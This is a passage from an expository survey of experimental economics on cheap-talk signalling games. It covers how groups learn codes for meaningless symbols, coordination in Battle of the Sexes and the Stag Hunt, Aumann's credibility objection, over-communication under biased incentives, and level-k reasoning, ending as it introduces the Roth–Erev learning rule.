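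If being right is worth only 500 to the receiver, she expects 300 from acting on A under the same pattern, so she keeps to the safe action and senders have no incentive to continue the pattern. She needs to be at least 80% sure of the state, compared with 57% in the earlier case. When receivers need to be surer, the signalling system has a smaller basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which a population moves to that equilibrium.

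The experiments support this. When the senders disliked the signalling system, groups moved towards it less often, although some still ended there. When its basin of attraction was also small, pooling prevailed. Groups in these games had 40 periods to find a code, twice as many as the groups that found one in the basic game.

These results make the experiment more convincing as a test of the evolutionary theory, because players seem to have responded to the payoffs. If they had looked for a code merely because the experimenters gave them symbols to send, they should have found one just as readily when senders had a reason to avoid it. Groups with the same payoffs also reached different outcomes, which shows that the result can depend on accidents early in the game.

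The last change restored the basic payoffs but took away the population history. Players now saw only the results of their own matches. Instead of six messages a period, a receiver saw one, and a sender learned nothing about what the other senders were doing. The groups moved much less strongly towards a code, and in period 20 they were well behind the groups with a history. (Later experimenters gave players without a history more time, with better results.)

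### How much the players brought with them

Blume and colleagues write that the participants established meanings over time for messages that were initially meaningless. This is accurate for the symbols, since a receiver could learn nothing about the state from an asterisk in period 1 but could identify the state from it in period 20. In the same survey, they write that there is no hope of meaningful communication unless messages have a literal meaning or have acquired one in earlier play, and the first period of the experiment supports that. Their description does not cover what the players brought with them, and Crawford remarks that it can be difficult to stop people "smuggling a common language into the laboratory".

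The scrambled labels kept players from relying on any meaning a symbol already had, but the players still knew that symbols are used to inform others. They were adults who had used language all their lives, and written instructions had told them that there were two states and two actions, which action was right in which state, and that one player's message would reach another. Lewis's game also takes this knowledge for granted, but a theory of how signalling began would have to explain it.

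In the basic game with private symbols, a group only had to settle on one of two equally good codes. If an experimenter had tossed a coin at the start and announced which code to use, allowing for the computer's translations, the players could have communicated perfectly from period 1. The group needed one bit of shared information, but agreeing on a code usually took several periods. People who invent even a modest vocabulary have to settle many more such questions. They also have to decide what the words should distinguish, which the experimenters had already decided for these players.

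Practice may have helped too. Every group that played with private symbols had just spent 20 periods on the same game with letters. They couldn't reuse their code, because the new symbols bore no relation to the letters, but they knew the game, and most had seen a group reach agreement and knew that the record was worth reading. This may be why one group with private symbols agreed by period 7, when the groups with letters had taken much longer on average. The conflicting readings of A and B may also have slowed the earlier groups. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters would have needed groups that began with private symbols.

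The population history probably contributed the most. It showed every message alongside the state in which it was sent, which encouraged players to treat the message as a sign of the state. It was also public, so players had some reason to believe that others had drawn the same conclusion from it. Lewis wanted precedents to produce this shared belief, but the members of his populations learn about precedents from their own encounters and from what other people tell them. Nobody in a real speech community can consult a complete record of what has been said and the facts that prompted it.

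The treatment without a history is therefore closer to Lewis's story than the treatments with one, and players had the most trouble in it. In 20 periods, a receiver without a history sees each state only about ten times, and the messages come from six senders who may be using different codes. When she and a sender succeed, neither can tell whether the rest of the group would have understood. The experiment gives good evidence that a dozen people can agree on the meaning of two arbitrary symbols when they can see how the whole group uses them, but much weaker evidence that they can do so from their own successes and failures alone.

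## Crawford's 1998 survey of the evidence

Most experimenters in the 1990s let players use a language they already shared. In his 1998 survey, Crawford sorted experiments on cheap talk by what the messages were about and by whether the players shared a language before the game. A message can be about private information, as the sexton's lanterns are, or about an intention, such as "I'll wait at the station". The sexton cannot change what the troops do, but a person who has announced a plan can still do something else.

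Crawford found many experiments in which players who shared a language communicated their intentions, a few in which such players communicated private information, and only Blume's two in which players communicated private information without a shared language. He lists none in which players announced their intentions using signals with no prior meaning.

Crawford thought it sensible to concentrate on intentions, because in most applications they seem to matter more than private information, and because it seems harder to decide how someone will use a message strategically than to work out its literal meaning. The second reason implies that Lewis's problem is the easier one, which is fair for people who already speak the same language but less so for people who start with nothing. Blume's groups usually needed many periods to settle the meaning of two symbols, and Meidinger (2018), in *Cooperation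 and evolution of meaning in senders-receivers games*, quotes the economist Colin Camerer's remark that creating meaning from scratch is "deceivingly difficult". Crawford did see a use for games without a common language, even for negotiators who speak the same language but come from different cultures.

In most of the experiments on intentions, players played many rounds with randomly matched, anonymous partners, knew the payoffs, and earned money according to the results. Some experimenters supplied a common language by letting the players talk or write freely, while others let them send only the names of the available actions.

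### Who gets to speak

In the game economists call Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Each must choose where to go without knowing the other's choice. In a version that Meidinger describes as similar to the one in the experiments, each gets 3 if they meet at his or her own favourite place, 1 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they go to different places.

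Both ways of meeting are equilibria, but the players' positions are symmetric, so they have no basis for deciding who should give way. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each goes to their own favourite place three times in four. Insisting then succeeds one time in four, for a payoff of 3, and giving way succeeds three times in four, for a payoff of 1, so either choice has an average payoff of 0.75. The players meet only 37.5% of the time, and each would do better by always giving way to a partner who always insisted.

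In 1987 Joseph Farrell modelled how talk could help players coordinate. Both players announce a plan at the same moment. If the plans are compatible, they carry them out, and if not, they choose as if they had not talked. With the payoffs above, each player announces his or her own favourite nine times in ten, because the other may give way, so the plans are compatible only 18% of the time. Some pairs still meet by luck after a failed exchange, which brings the total to 49%. Further rounds of talk raise it towards 50% but never beyond. If only one player can speak, that player names a favourite place and the other goes there, so they always meet.

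Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared these arrangements. The table sets the results that Crawford reports beside what Farrell's model gives for payoffs of 3 and 1:

| Talk before play | Farrell's model | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 41% |
| Both speak, one round | 49% | 55% |
| Both speak, three rounds | 50% | 63% |
| One speaks | 100% | 95% |

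When one player spoke, the pair almost always ended up at the speaker's favourite equilibrium. Crawford calls the results very close to the predictions of Farrell's model. The model gets the order of the results right, but players who had three rounds of talk did clearly better than it predicts. They may have found a way of taking turns or conceding that the model leaves out. In *Modeling Strategic Communication* (2017), Crawford suggested that people outside the laboratory, who can speak freely, probably solve such problems much more efficiently than the model implies.

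The benefit of two-way talk is also somewhat uncertain. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, give 48% rather than 41% as the rate without talk in the same experiment, which would leave a gain of only seven points from one round. They add that players could stay silent, and that 27% of those in the two-way treatment did so. The advantage of a single speaker is better supported. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, by Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), people played a version in which each player also knew something the other did not, and again earned more when only one of them spoke.

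A shared language therefore does not solve the problem by itself, because the players also need to know whose proposal to follow. Farrell and Rabin note that when this is unclear, a rigid social convention may do better than talk. Lewis's telephone rule is one such convention. When a call drops, both people are in the same position, so they need a rule that treats the original caller differently.

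A proposal can also come from outside the game. Crawford describes an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio in which the players could not communicate, but the experimenters publicly suggested an equilibrium, which the players were free to ignore. When the suggested equilibrium was one of three equally good and fair ones, 98% coordinated on it, against 40% without a suggestion. Only 17% to 25% coordinated on it when it was inefficient, and 16% when it was unfair. The suggestion worked as a focal point when the players had no reason to prefer another equilibrium, but most of them ignored it when they did have a reason.

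### Talk as reassurance

In the Stag Hunt, the players agree on which outcome is best and the difficulty is risk. Two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin name Artemis and Calliope, must each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes two people, or rabbits, which one can catch alone. Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
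| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. If Artemis thinks that Calliope will hunt stag with probability p, she expects a payoff of 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits. Stag is better only if p is above 7/8, so a small doubt about Calliope is enough to make Artemis hunt rabbits.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested a similar game. The safe action paid 800 whatever the partner did, and the risky one paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise, so the risky action is worth choosing only if the partner is at least 80% likely to choose it too. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reports that in the last 11 of the experiment's 22 rounds, pairs reached the efficient outcome 0% of the time without talk, 53% when one player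 spoke and 90% when both did.

Letting only one player speak worked best in Battle of the Sexes, where two proposals can clash. In the Stag Hunt two messages are unlikely to clash, and Crawford concludes that they reassure the players. When only Artemis speaks, she hears nothing from Calliope and still has to be 80% sure that Calliope believed her.

Ellingsen and Östling make this more precise by assuming that people differ in how far they think ahead. A cautious player who expects her partner to choose at random will hunt rabbits and honestly say so if she alone can speak. If both can speak, she hears her partner announce a plan to hunt the stag, believes it, and hunts the stag too. Two-way talk therefore leads some cautious players to hunt the stag when they would have hunted rabbits under one-way talk.

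Later evidence does not always favour two speakers. Ellingsen and Östling cite a 2005 experiment by Anthony Burton, Graham Loomes and Martin Sefton, with somewhat different payoffs, in which pairs reached the efficient outcome 52% of the time with one speaker and 34% with two. Results in both experiments varied considerably between sessions, so what happened in the early rounds may have determined what a group did later.

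### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should not help in the hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0. Suppose Artemis says that she will hunt stag. She wants Calliope to hunt stag whether or not she means it, because she then gets 9 instead of 0 if she hunts stag herself, and 8 instead of 7 if she hunts rabbits. She would make the announcement in either case, so Calliope learns nothing from it.

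Farrell and Rabin separate two properties that a credible announcement might need. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling. They recognized the strength of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt. Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of decisions matters. If Artemis has already chosen rabbits when she speaks, Aumann is right. If she speaks before deciding, she may talk herself into hunting stag, because she expects Calliope to believe her.

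Cooper and colleagues' result does not refute Aumann directly, because in their game a player who takes the safe action gets 800 whatever the partner does, so she has no positive reason to deceive anyone. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, therefore compared that game with one in which a player who took the safe action got 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not. Each of the 160 students at the University of Manchester played one game for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" with the name of an action.

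| | First game (safe action always pays 800) | Second game (safe action pays 900 or 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome without talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Efficient outcome with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who announced the risky action | 85.5% | 81% |
| Efficient outcome after both announced it | 93% | 25% |

Players announced the risky action about equally often in both games, but in the second they usually did not take it. When both had announced it, each player took it only about half the time. The risk was worthwhile only if a partner took the risky action at least seven times in eight, so the best plan was to announce it and then play safe. These results fit Aumann's argument well, although talk had a small effect that he did not predict.

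Clark and colleagues also tried a third game, in which even a player who meant to play safe wanted the partner to know it. Announcements were now more trustworthy, but fewer than half named the risky action, and most pairs settled on the safe outcome. Players may have found that outcome good enough, since it paid 900 and the best outcome paid 1,000. Honest talk lets players reach the outcome they aim for, which isn't always the best one.

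Charness got a very different result in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a written message before both chose their actions. The payoffs gave the sender the motive to mislead that Aumann had described, yet pairs reached the efficient outcome 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. Receivers were right to trust the messages, because senders who announced the risky action nearly always took it.

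The riskiness of the games can't explain the gap between Barcelona and Manchester. One of Charness's three versions required the same seven-eighths confidence as Clark and colleagues' second game, and its pairs did just as well as those in the other two. His senders also didn't simply feel bound by what they had written. In a control game in which cheating always earned more, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, and only 12% of those did. Two remaining differences might matter. In Barcelona only one player in each pair sent a message, and the players wrote on paper instead of using a computer.

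Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion by making senders choose their action before writing the message. Messages then helped much less, and behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction. Aumann's argument seems to hold for people who have already decided what to do, but people who speak first often do as they said. Announcing an intention also differs in this way from reporting private information, because the sexton cannot make his message true after sending it.

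### Bargaining and the cost of lying

The survey has much less on private information with a common language. Crawford reports that an experiment by John Dickhaut, Kevin McCabe and Arijit Mukherji gave some support to his and Sobel's prediction that senders reveal less as interests diverge. He also reports some support for Rabin's theory of credible messages. He gives more space to a bargaining study by Kathleen Valley, Leigh Thompson, Robert Gibbons and Max Bazerman.

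They used a double auction, in which a seller and a buyer each know what an item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Each names a price, and they trade if the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks. The seller has a reason to ask for more than her value and the buyer to offer less than his, so they sometimes miss a trade that would benefit both. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and trades happen at the midpoint of the two prices. In the best equilibrium, they trade only if the item is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller. For example, a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48 and a seller who values it at 50 asks about 58, so they don't trade. On average, they lose about 16% of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no equilibrium can remove all such losses, even under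 different trading rules.

People who could communicate before naming prices did better than the theory allows. Crawford reports that, whether they wrote or met face to face, they often revealed enough to agree on a single price or split the difference. The published version of the study, *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* by Valley, Thompson and colleagues, finds that the advantage was especially large for face-to-face talk.

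Valley and her co-authors concluded that talk may not be cheap, even when it is anonymous. If it were, the buyer would understate his value whenever that got him a better price. Farrell and Rabin concluded that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie. If people dislike lying, their messages affect their payoffs directly, so they are not playing the game the theorists analysed. Results like these are therefore weak evidence against the theory of cheap talk, but good evidence that it leaves out something that affects what people say.

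### When the players have no common language

Crawford concludes from Blume's two studies that informative communication usually emerged with or without a common language, though more slowly without one. The evolutionary theories did well when the players' interests were close and less well when they diverged.

The first conclusion is sound, but the common language in the basic game consisted of only two letters that everyone saw alike. The comparison of speeds is weak because the groups with private symbols had already practised with those letters. The weaker support where interests diverge is hard to interpret because, as Crawford notes, the evolutionary theories rule out fewer outcomes there.

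His remark about players smuggling a language into the laboratory is a footnote to these studies, but it is relevant to the whole survey. In the experiments on intentions, the experimenters supply the language. A player who can send only "1" or "2" before choosing 1 or 2 can easily see what "1" means. Meidinger objects that such designs skip a step, since players must agree on what messages mean before they can use them to agree on what to do. The 95% in Battle of the Sexes is therefore evidence about how people use a language, not about how they would acquire one.

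In another footnote, Crawford suggests how to choose between economists' two kinds of theory. Evolutionary theories suit situations in which the meanings of messages change about as fast as their uses. Theories like Farrell's, which assume a shared language, suit those in which meanings change much more slowly, so one can treat them as fixed while people work out how to use the messages.

Clark and colleagues' second game is an example of the slower kind. "I intend to choose" meant the same in the tenth round as in the first, and the players only had to learn how far to trust it. Blume's asterisk had no meaning apart from the way senders had come to use it, so learning what it meant could not be separated from learning how far to trust it.

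Many real cases must lie between these two. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, had groups of nine each announce a number before choosing one, over eight rounds. They warn that in repeated play, players can't be sure a message will keep its original meaning once people have failed to act on it. A phrase that everyone says and nobody acts on may in time become a polite formula instead of a false promise. Farrell's theory can't account for this change because it takes the meanings of words as given.

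## Experiments where interests differ, 1995 to 2018

Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that senders reveal less as their aims move away from the receiver's. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) first tested this directly in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. They reduced the engineer's problem to four states and four actions. A sender could name any state or any run of neighbouring states, such as "2 or 3", giving ten possible messages. Four senders and four receivers kept their roles for 12 rounds and were paired at random, so each pair played together about three times.

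As the bias grew, messages became less informative, and receivers matched the action to the state less often and earned less. The drop in matches was weak between adjacent levels of bias but clear between levels further apart. Support for exact equilibrium was mixed. Choices fitted several equilibria at once when the bias was low and none when it was higher.

The experimental design explains some of this apparent trust. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, point out that with four equally likely states, a receiver who learns nothing is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If he chooses 2 after the message "2" and 3 after the message "3", he looks half the time like a receiver who believes every message. Later experimenters chose parameters so that trusting and indifferent receivers would act differently.

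### Partial common interest

Exact equilibrium is a lot to ask of people who have just learned a game. Blume, DeJong and colleagues, in *Evolution of communication with partial common interest*, published in 2001, tested a more modest prediction about which states receivers would learn to tell apart. It depends on a condition called partial common interest. As Blume and colleagues define it in their survey, a division of the states into groups meets the condition if three things are true:

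1. Senders in each group prefer the actions that would suit the receiver if she knew their group to any other action she might sensibly take.
2. No action would suit the receiver for two different groups.
3. No finer division has both of these properties.

The employer in the earlier example could not tell strong candidates from weak ones, because the weak ones would rather pass for strong than get the trainee post. If there are also accountants, both they and the employer want them in the accounts office. If strong and weak candidates would dislike that office even more than the trainee post, the accountants form one group and the strong and weak candidates form another. Dividing the second group would break the first rule, since weak candidates prefer the general post to the trainee post they would get if the employer knew they were weak.

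The condition predicts only that senders will reveal what none of them would want to hide. It makes no prediction in the engineer's game, because wherever one draws a boundary, an engineer whose bridge is just below it would like the minister to think it is just above.

The 2001 experiment had three states and five actions. Each state had its own best action for a receiver who knew the state. A fourth action was best if she knew only that the state was 1 or 2, and the fifth was best if she knew nothing about it. As in the 1998 experiment, six senders and six receivers met at random and saw a population history after every period. In some groups the messages had no prior meaning. In others they were the numbers 1 to 5, which matched the labels of the receiver's actions, so a sender who wrote "4" seemed to be recommending action 4.

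Every group first played 20 periods of Game 1, in which all senders wanted the receiver to know the state. It then played 40 periods of one of the other three games:

| Game | Senders' interests | Prediction from partial common interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all prefer full revelation | receivers tell all three states apart |
| 2 | senders in two states prefer full revelation, which is an equilibrium | receivers tell state 3 from states 1 and 2 |
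| 3 | senders in only one state prefer it, though it is still an equilibrium | the same |
| 4 | senders in state 2 would rather pass for state 1, so it is not an equilibrium | the same |

Some communication developed in all four games, whether or not the messages began with a meaning. In Games 2, 3 and 4, senders in state 3 tended to send messages that distinguished them from the other senders, and the distinction was clearer when the messages were numbers. In the 1997 working paper, Blume and colleagues add that communication was less likely to emerge when messages had no literal meaning.

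The prediction was therefore reliable but coarse, since it does not cover what happens between states 1 and 2. The experimenters also tried three criteria that made stronger predictions but were less reliable: choosing the equilibrium that conveys the most information, the one both players would prefer in advance, or the ones that pass Farrell's test. None predicted behaviour in all the games, and sometimes the players reached no equilibrium at all.

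### A stable outcome outside any equilibrium

The strangest result came from Game 4 when the messages were numbers. In the last five of the 40 periods, senders in state 1 always got their favourite action, although no equilibrium of the game includes that action. Senders in state 2 often imitated them, but not often enough to make receivers stop believing the message. The rest of the time they asked for their own favourite action, which showed that they were in state 2, and receivers gave it to them, although a receiver who knew the state was 2 would have earned more from a different action. The experimenters call this "sucker behavior".

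The job candidates' payoffs show how this can last, because strong and weak candidates have the same kind of incentives as senders in states 1 and 2. If weak candidates honestly ask for the general post, an employer who grants it gets 2, though she would get 3 by giving them the trainee post. But as long as employers grant the request, weak candidates get 2 from asking and only 1 from pretending to be strong, so they have no reason to pretend. Strong candidates can then say they are strong and get the specialist post. Employers earn 3 from strong candidates and 2 from weak ones, an average of 2.5, compared with 2 in the only equilibrium outcome, where everyone gets the general post.

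So employers gain as a group from being indulgent, but each would gain more by being the only one to take advantage of the weak candidates' honesty. If more than a third of employers did so, weak candidates would do better to claim to be strong. Once more than half of the weak candidates made that claim, employers would do better to stop believing it.

Receivers could see from the population history which senders were asking for what, so they had the information to behave differently. Game 1 may have encouraged the habit of following advice, because doing so had benefited receivers for 20 periods, but the habit lasted through 40 more periods in which it did not always benefit them. Senders learned more than receivers did. At first some recommended actions that were good for the receiver and bad for themselves, but by the end almost all either asked for what they wanted or imitated senders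 in another state to avoid detection.

### More talk than theory allows

Cai and Wang (2006) designed a closer copy of the Crawford–Sobel game. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the receiver's action was a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points minus 10 × d^1.4, where d was the distance between the action and the state. The sender's payoff followed the same formula, but with d measured from the state plus a bias. The sender could name one or more states, and if he named several, the computer sent the receiver one of them at random.

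The 92 students in the main sessions, mostly UCLA undergraduates, never met the same partner twice, and the computer reassigned their roles every round. They knew all the payoffs. Since the states are 2 apart, honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 1. At a bias of 1.2, the sender can at most separate 1 and 3 from the higher states in equilibrium, and at a bias of 2, only 1 from the rest. At a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling.

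The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those Cai and Wang observed. A correlation of 1 means two numbers move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Bias | State and message: predicted | actual | Message and action: predicted | actual | State and action: predicted | actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
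| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.21 |

Every observed correlation fell as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But when the bias was above 1, senders revealed more than they would in any equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Experimenters have found this over-communication many times since.

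Over-communication did not make receivers much better informed. At biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions followed the state less closely than in equilibrium, because trusting receivers often met senders who exaggerated. At a bias of 4, receivers averaged 66 points, but they could have expected 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders gained about as much as receivers lost, so average earnings across all players were almost exactly what equilibrium predicts, even though people were not playing the equilibrium.

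The messages at a bias of 4 did contain some information:

| Message received | Times sent | Average state | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers discounted high messages heavily, but not quite enough. Even a receiver who knew how senders behaved would have averaged only about 77 points, five more than by always choosing 5 and far short of the 110 possible with knowledge of the true state. Senders revealed more of the truth than theory allows, but this information was worth little to receivers.

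Cai and Wang tested whether receivers were deferring to a better-informed player. If so, receivers should have trusted senders less when the senders' own information was sometimes wrong. But in one session the computer gave senders a random signal a tenth of the time, and the results were much the same. Inexperience did not explain the pattern either. In a 31-round session with a bias of 4, the correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. The players in the 2001 experiment did become less gullible, but they had a population history and more periods, and they played with the same few partners repeatedly.

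Misplaced trust can also have bigger effects on what people do. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, which Blume and colleagues describe, a buyer bid for an asset whose quality only the seller knew. In theory, buyers should be so wary that no trade takes place, even if sellers can talk. When sellers could call the asset low, medium or high quality, more trades took place, mainly because buyers believed the praise and often paid more than the asset was worth to them.

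### Reasoning a few steps from the truth

To explain their results, Cai and Wang used an idea that Crawford had developed to model announcements of intentions. In level-k models, players think ahead by different numbers of steps. Each assumes that the other thinks one step less, and chooses the best reply to that. In most games, modellers assume that the least thoughtful player chooses at random, but Crawford assumed that the least thoughtful sender tells the truth. A sender who chose messages at random would already be babbling, and the model would never leave that equilibrium.

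At a bias of 4, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects to be believed, so he reports the state plus 4, or 9 if the sum is higher than 9. A level-1 receiver expects this and corrects for it. If she hears "9", she thinks the state is 5, 7 or 9 and chooses 7. A level-2 sender expects the correction and says "9" whatever the state is. A level-2 receiver therefore learns nothing from "9" and chooses 5, as she would in the babbling equilibrium.

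Cai and Wang compared these rules with the choices of 32 students over 31 rounds. They counted a student as following a rule if more than 60% of the student's choices were within one point of the rule's prediction. They also allowed for sophisticated players, who choose the best reply to what people in the session actually did.

| Level | Message in states 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Action after messages 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Students as senders | Students as receivers |
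|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | always 9 | always 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Sophisticated | 7, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 4 | 9 |
| None of these | | | 8 | 6 |

Two students' choices fitted the level-0 rule in both roles. As honest senders they could expect 23 points a round, half the 46 that a level-1 sender could expect.

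The classification is less firm than the table suggests. Level-2 and sophisticated senders behave differently only in state 1, and a level-2 receiver acts the same as an equilibrium receiver. The model matched the overall results well only when Cai and Wang assumed that the unclassified students told the truth as senders, or believed the message as receivers, half the time and acted at random otherwise. They also tested quantal response equilibrium, in which players predict each other's behavior correctly but make mistakes, more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. It also explained the communication pattern reasonably well.

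Senders' choice of messages favours the level-k account. As Blume and colleagues note, the equilibrium allows a babbling sender to use any message, but reasoning that starts from truth-telling leads to "9", by far the most common message. Mistakes alone would not explain why players favoured "9", because swapping the messages would not change the payoffs.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), as summarized by Blume and colleagues, tracked senders' eyes to study how they reach their decisions. The state was a number from 1 to 5 and the bias was 0, 1 or 2. Senders again revealed more than equilibrium predicts, and they spent too much time looking at the payoffs for the true state. To find an equilibrium, a sender would also have to consider what he would say in the other states, because the receiver's reading of a message depends on all of them. A level-1 sender doesn't need to do this because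 he expects the receiver to take his words literally.

The senders' pupils also dilated more around the moment of sending when the deception was larger. They may have felt guilty or found deceiving hard work, and pupil size does not distinguish the two. An experiment by Wood suggests that both may contribute. Wood estimated a model of players who think ahead by different numbers of steps and may also prefer to tell the truth. Limited reasoning and a preference for truth both helped to explain the choices, but limited reasoning was more important.

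Level-k models usually describe how people play a game for the first time, but they also fit the late periods of Game 4 in the 2001 experiment surprisingly well. This suggests that literal meaning can keep influencing players long after they have learned that senders take advantage of it.

### A third message

No experiment had cleanly tested Farrell's neologism-proofness. Lai and Lim point out that in the 2001 games it either picked the same equilibrium as efficiency or rejected every equilibrium. In a later experiment by Kawagoe and Takizawa, level-k again did better than the refinements, but senders could send only the messages "I am type A" and "I am type B". They had no way to send a new message, so Farrell's test could not be applied.

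Lai and Lim therefore built two games with two equally likely states, s and t. The sender's payoff comes first:

| | Action L | Action C | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, state s | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 1, state t | 30, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |
| Game 2, state s | 50, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 2, state t | 10, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |

Both games have an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the state and gets 20, while the receiver gets 30. Both also have a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver chooses L, the sender averages 30 and the receiver gets 20. Neither equilibrium is better for both players, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

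Suppose the sender is revealing the state in equilibrium but could also say "I won't tell you which". Game 1 resembles the case in which Sally wanted to be a manager. A receiver who believes the sender's message chooses L, which makes the sender better off in either state, so the revealing equilibrium fails Farrell's test. In Game 2, a sender in state t would get 10 from L instead of the 20 he gets by revealing the state, so only a sender in state s would want to send the message. A receiver who realizes this will infer that the state is s and choose C. The sender then gets the same 20 as before, so the revealing equilibrium passes.

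Lai and Lim ran each game with two literal messages and again with a third that could serve as a neologism. Players kept to the revealing equilibrium more often where it passed Farrell's test. Senders tended to leave it when the new message was credible, and receivers' choices suggested that they understood which senders had a reason to use that message. This is good evidence for the reasoning behind the test in games where it selects an equilibrium.

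The experimenters then ran the games without a common language. Groups began with two meaningless symbols, and the experimenters added a third halfway through the session. In most groups the first two symbols came to stand for the two states before the third appeared. The third symbol was less likely to disrupt this code in Game 2 than in Game 1. Farrell's reasoning can explain this difference even though the symbols had no literal meanings. In Game 1, senders in both states gain if the new symbol comes to mean "no information". In Game 2, only senders in state s gain, so if they start using the symbol it comes to mean s. The groups varied much more than those with a common language, so the result is only a tendency.

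Farrell's test also rejects an equilibrium if anyone has a credible new message, however small the gain and however rarely the chance arises. In *Equilibrium selection in experimental cheap talk games*, de Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal (2015) instead measured an equilibrium's stability by how often credible departures are possible and how large they are. Their criterion never rejects every equilibrium, and it accounted for the results of several earlier experiments. Lai and Lim report that in another experiment by the same economists, Farrell's test did well when it selected a single equilibrium, and the new criterion was most useful when Farrell's test did not.

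### What a word comes to mean

Suppose the engineer can write only "a little" or "a lot". In the most informative equilibrium, "a little" means less than 0.3 if her bias is 0.1, but less than 0.1 if it is 0.2. Swapping the two messages would work equally well in equilibrium, but nobody would expect her to write "a lot" for the soundest bridges. Blume and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a message's prior meaning anchors its meaning in a particular game but does not fully determine it.

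In Cai and Wang's experiment, both the senders' bias and the literal meaning of the messages influenced how often senders chose "9". Truthful senders would have sent it in about a fifth of the rounds, but senders with a bias of 4 sent it in 57%. If its literal meaning had made no difference, "1" would have been just as likely to become the most common message. In the 2001 experiments, messages that began as clear recommendations likewise lost their meaning or acquired a new one.

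Exaggeration can also grow with practice. Minozzi and Woon gave each receiver two senders whose biases she did not know. The state was a whole number between −100 and 100, but senders could name any number from −150 to 150. Receivers did well at first by averaging the two messages, since exaggerations in opposite directions partly cancel. Over 24 or 32 rounds the senders exaggerated more and more, and communication broke down. Even so, they exaggerated much less than Minozzi and Woon's two models, one of them a level-k model, had predicted.

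Players' behaviour can also depend on how experimenters describe the states. In theory, a receiver facing a two-dimensional problem can learn everything from two biased senders by relying on each only in the direction where that sender's interests match the receiver's. Vespa and Wilson found that this worked fairly well when those directions were the horizontal and vertical axes that the players saw. When using those directions required rotating the axes mentally, full revelation disappeared and senders exaggerated in their own favour.

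If people dislike saying what is false, a vague message lets them conceal the truth without lying. Wood found that adding messages such as "the state is 1, 2, or 3" to the five exact ones improved communication. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters studied a leader who knew whether the state was low, intermediate or high and wanted a follower to contribute to a joint project. When only exact messages were available, leaders in the intermediate state often claimed that it was high. When vague messages were also available, they usually sent one. Leaders in the other two states generally said which one it was, so a vague message implied that the state was intermediate. The followers did not infer this, and the leaders kept sending vague messages.

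## Learning rules and the limits of convergence, 1998 to 2014

In Blume's 1998 experiment, the three groups without a public record fell well behind the others, which left open whether people can arrive at a code from their own successes and failures alone. Theorists took up the question with players much simpler than Lewis's. These players form no expectations about each other and tend to repeat whatever has worked.

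### A rule for repeating what worked

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed the best-known rule of this kind in 1995. A player attaches a weight to every option in every situation. The sexton has a weight for one lantern and a weight for two when the troops go by land, and another pair for when they go by sea. In the version that Blume and colleagues fitted to the 1998 data, the weight Q of option j changes each time the player meets the same situation again:

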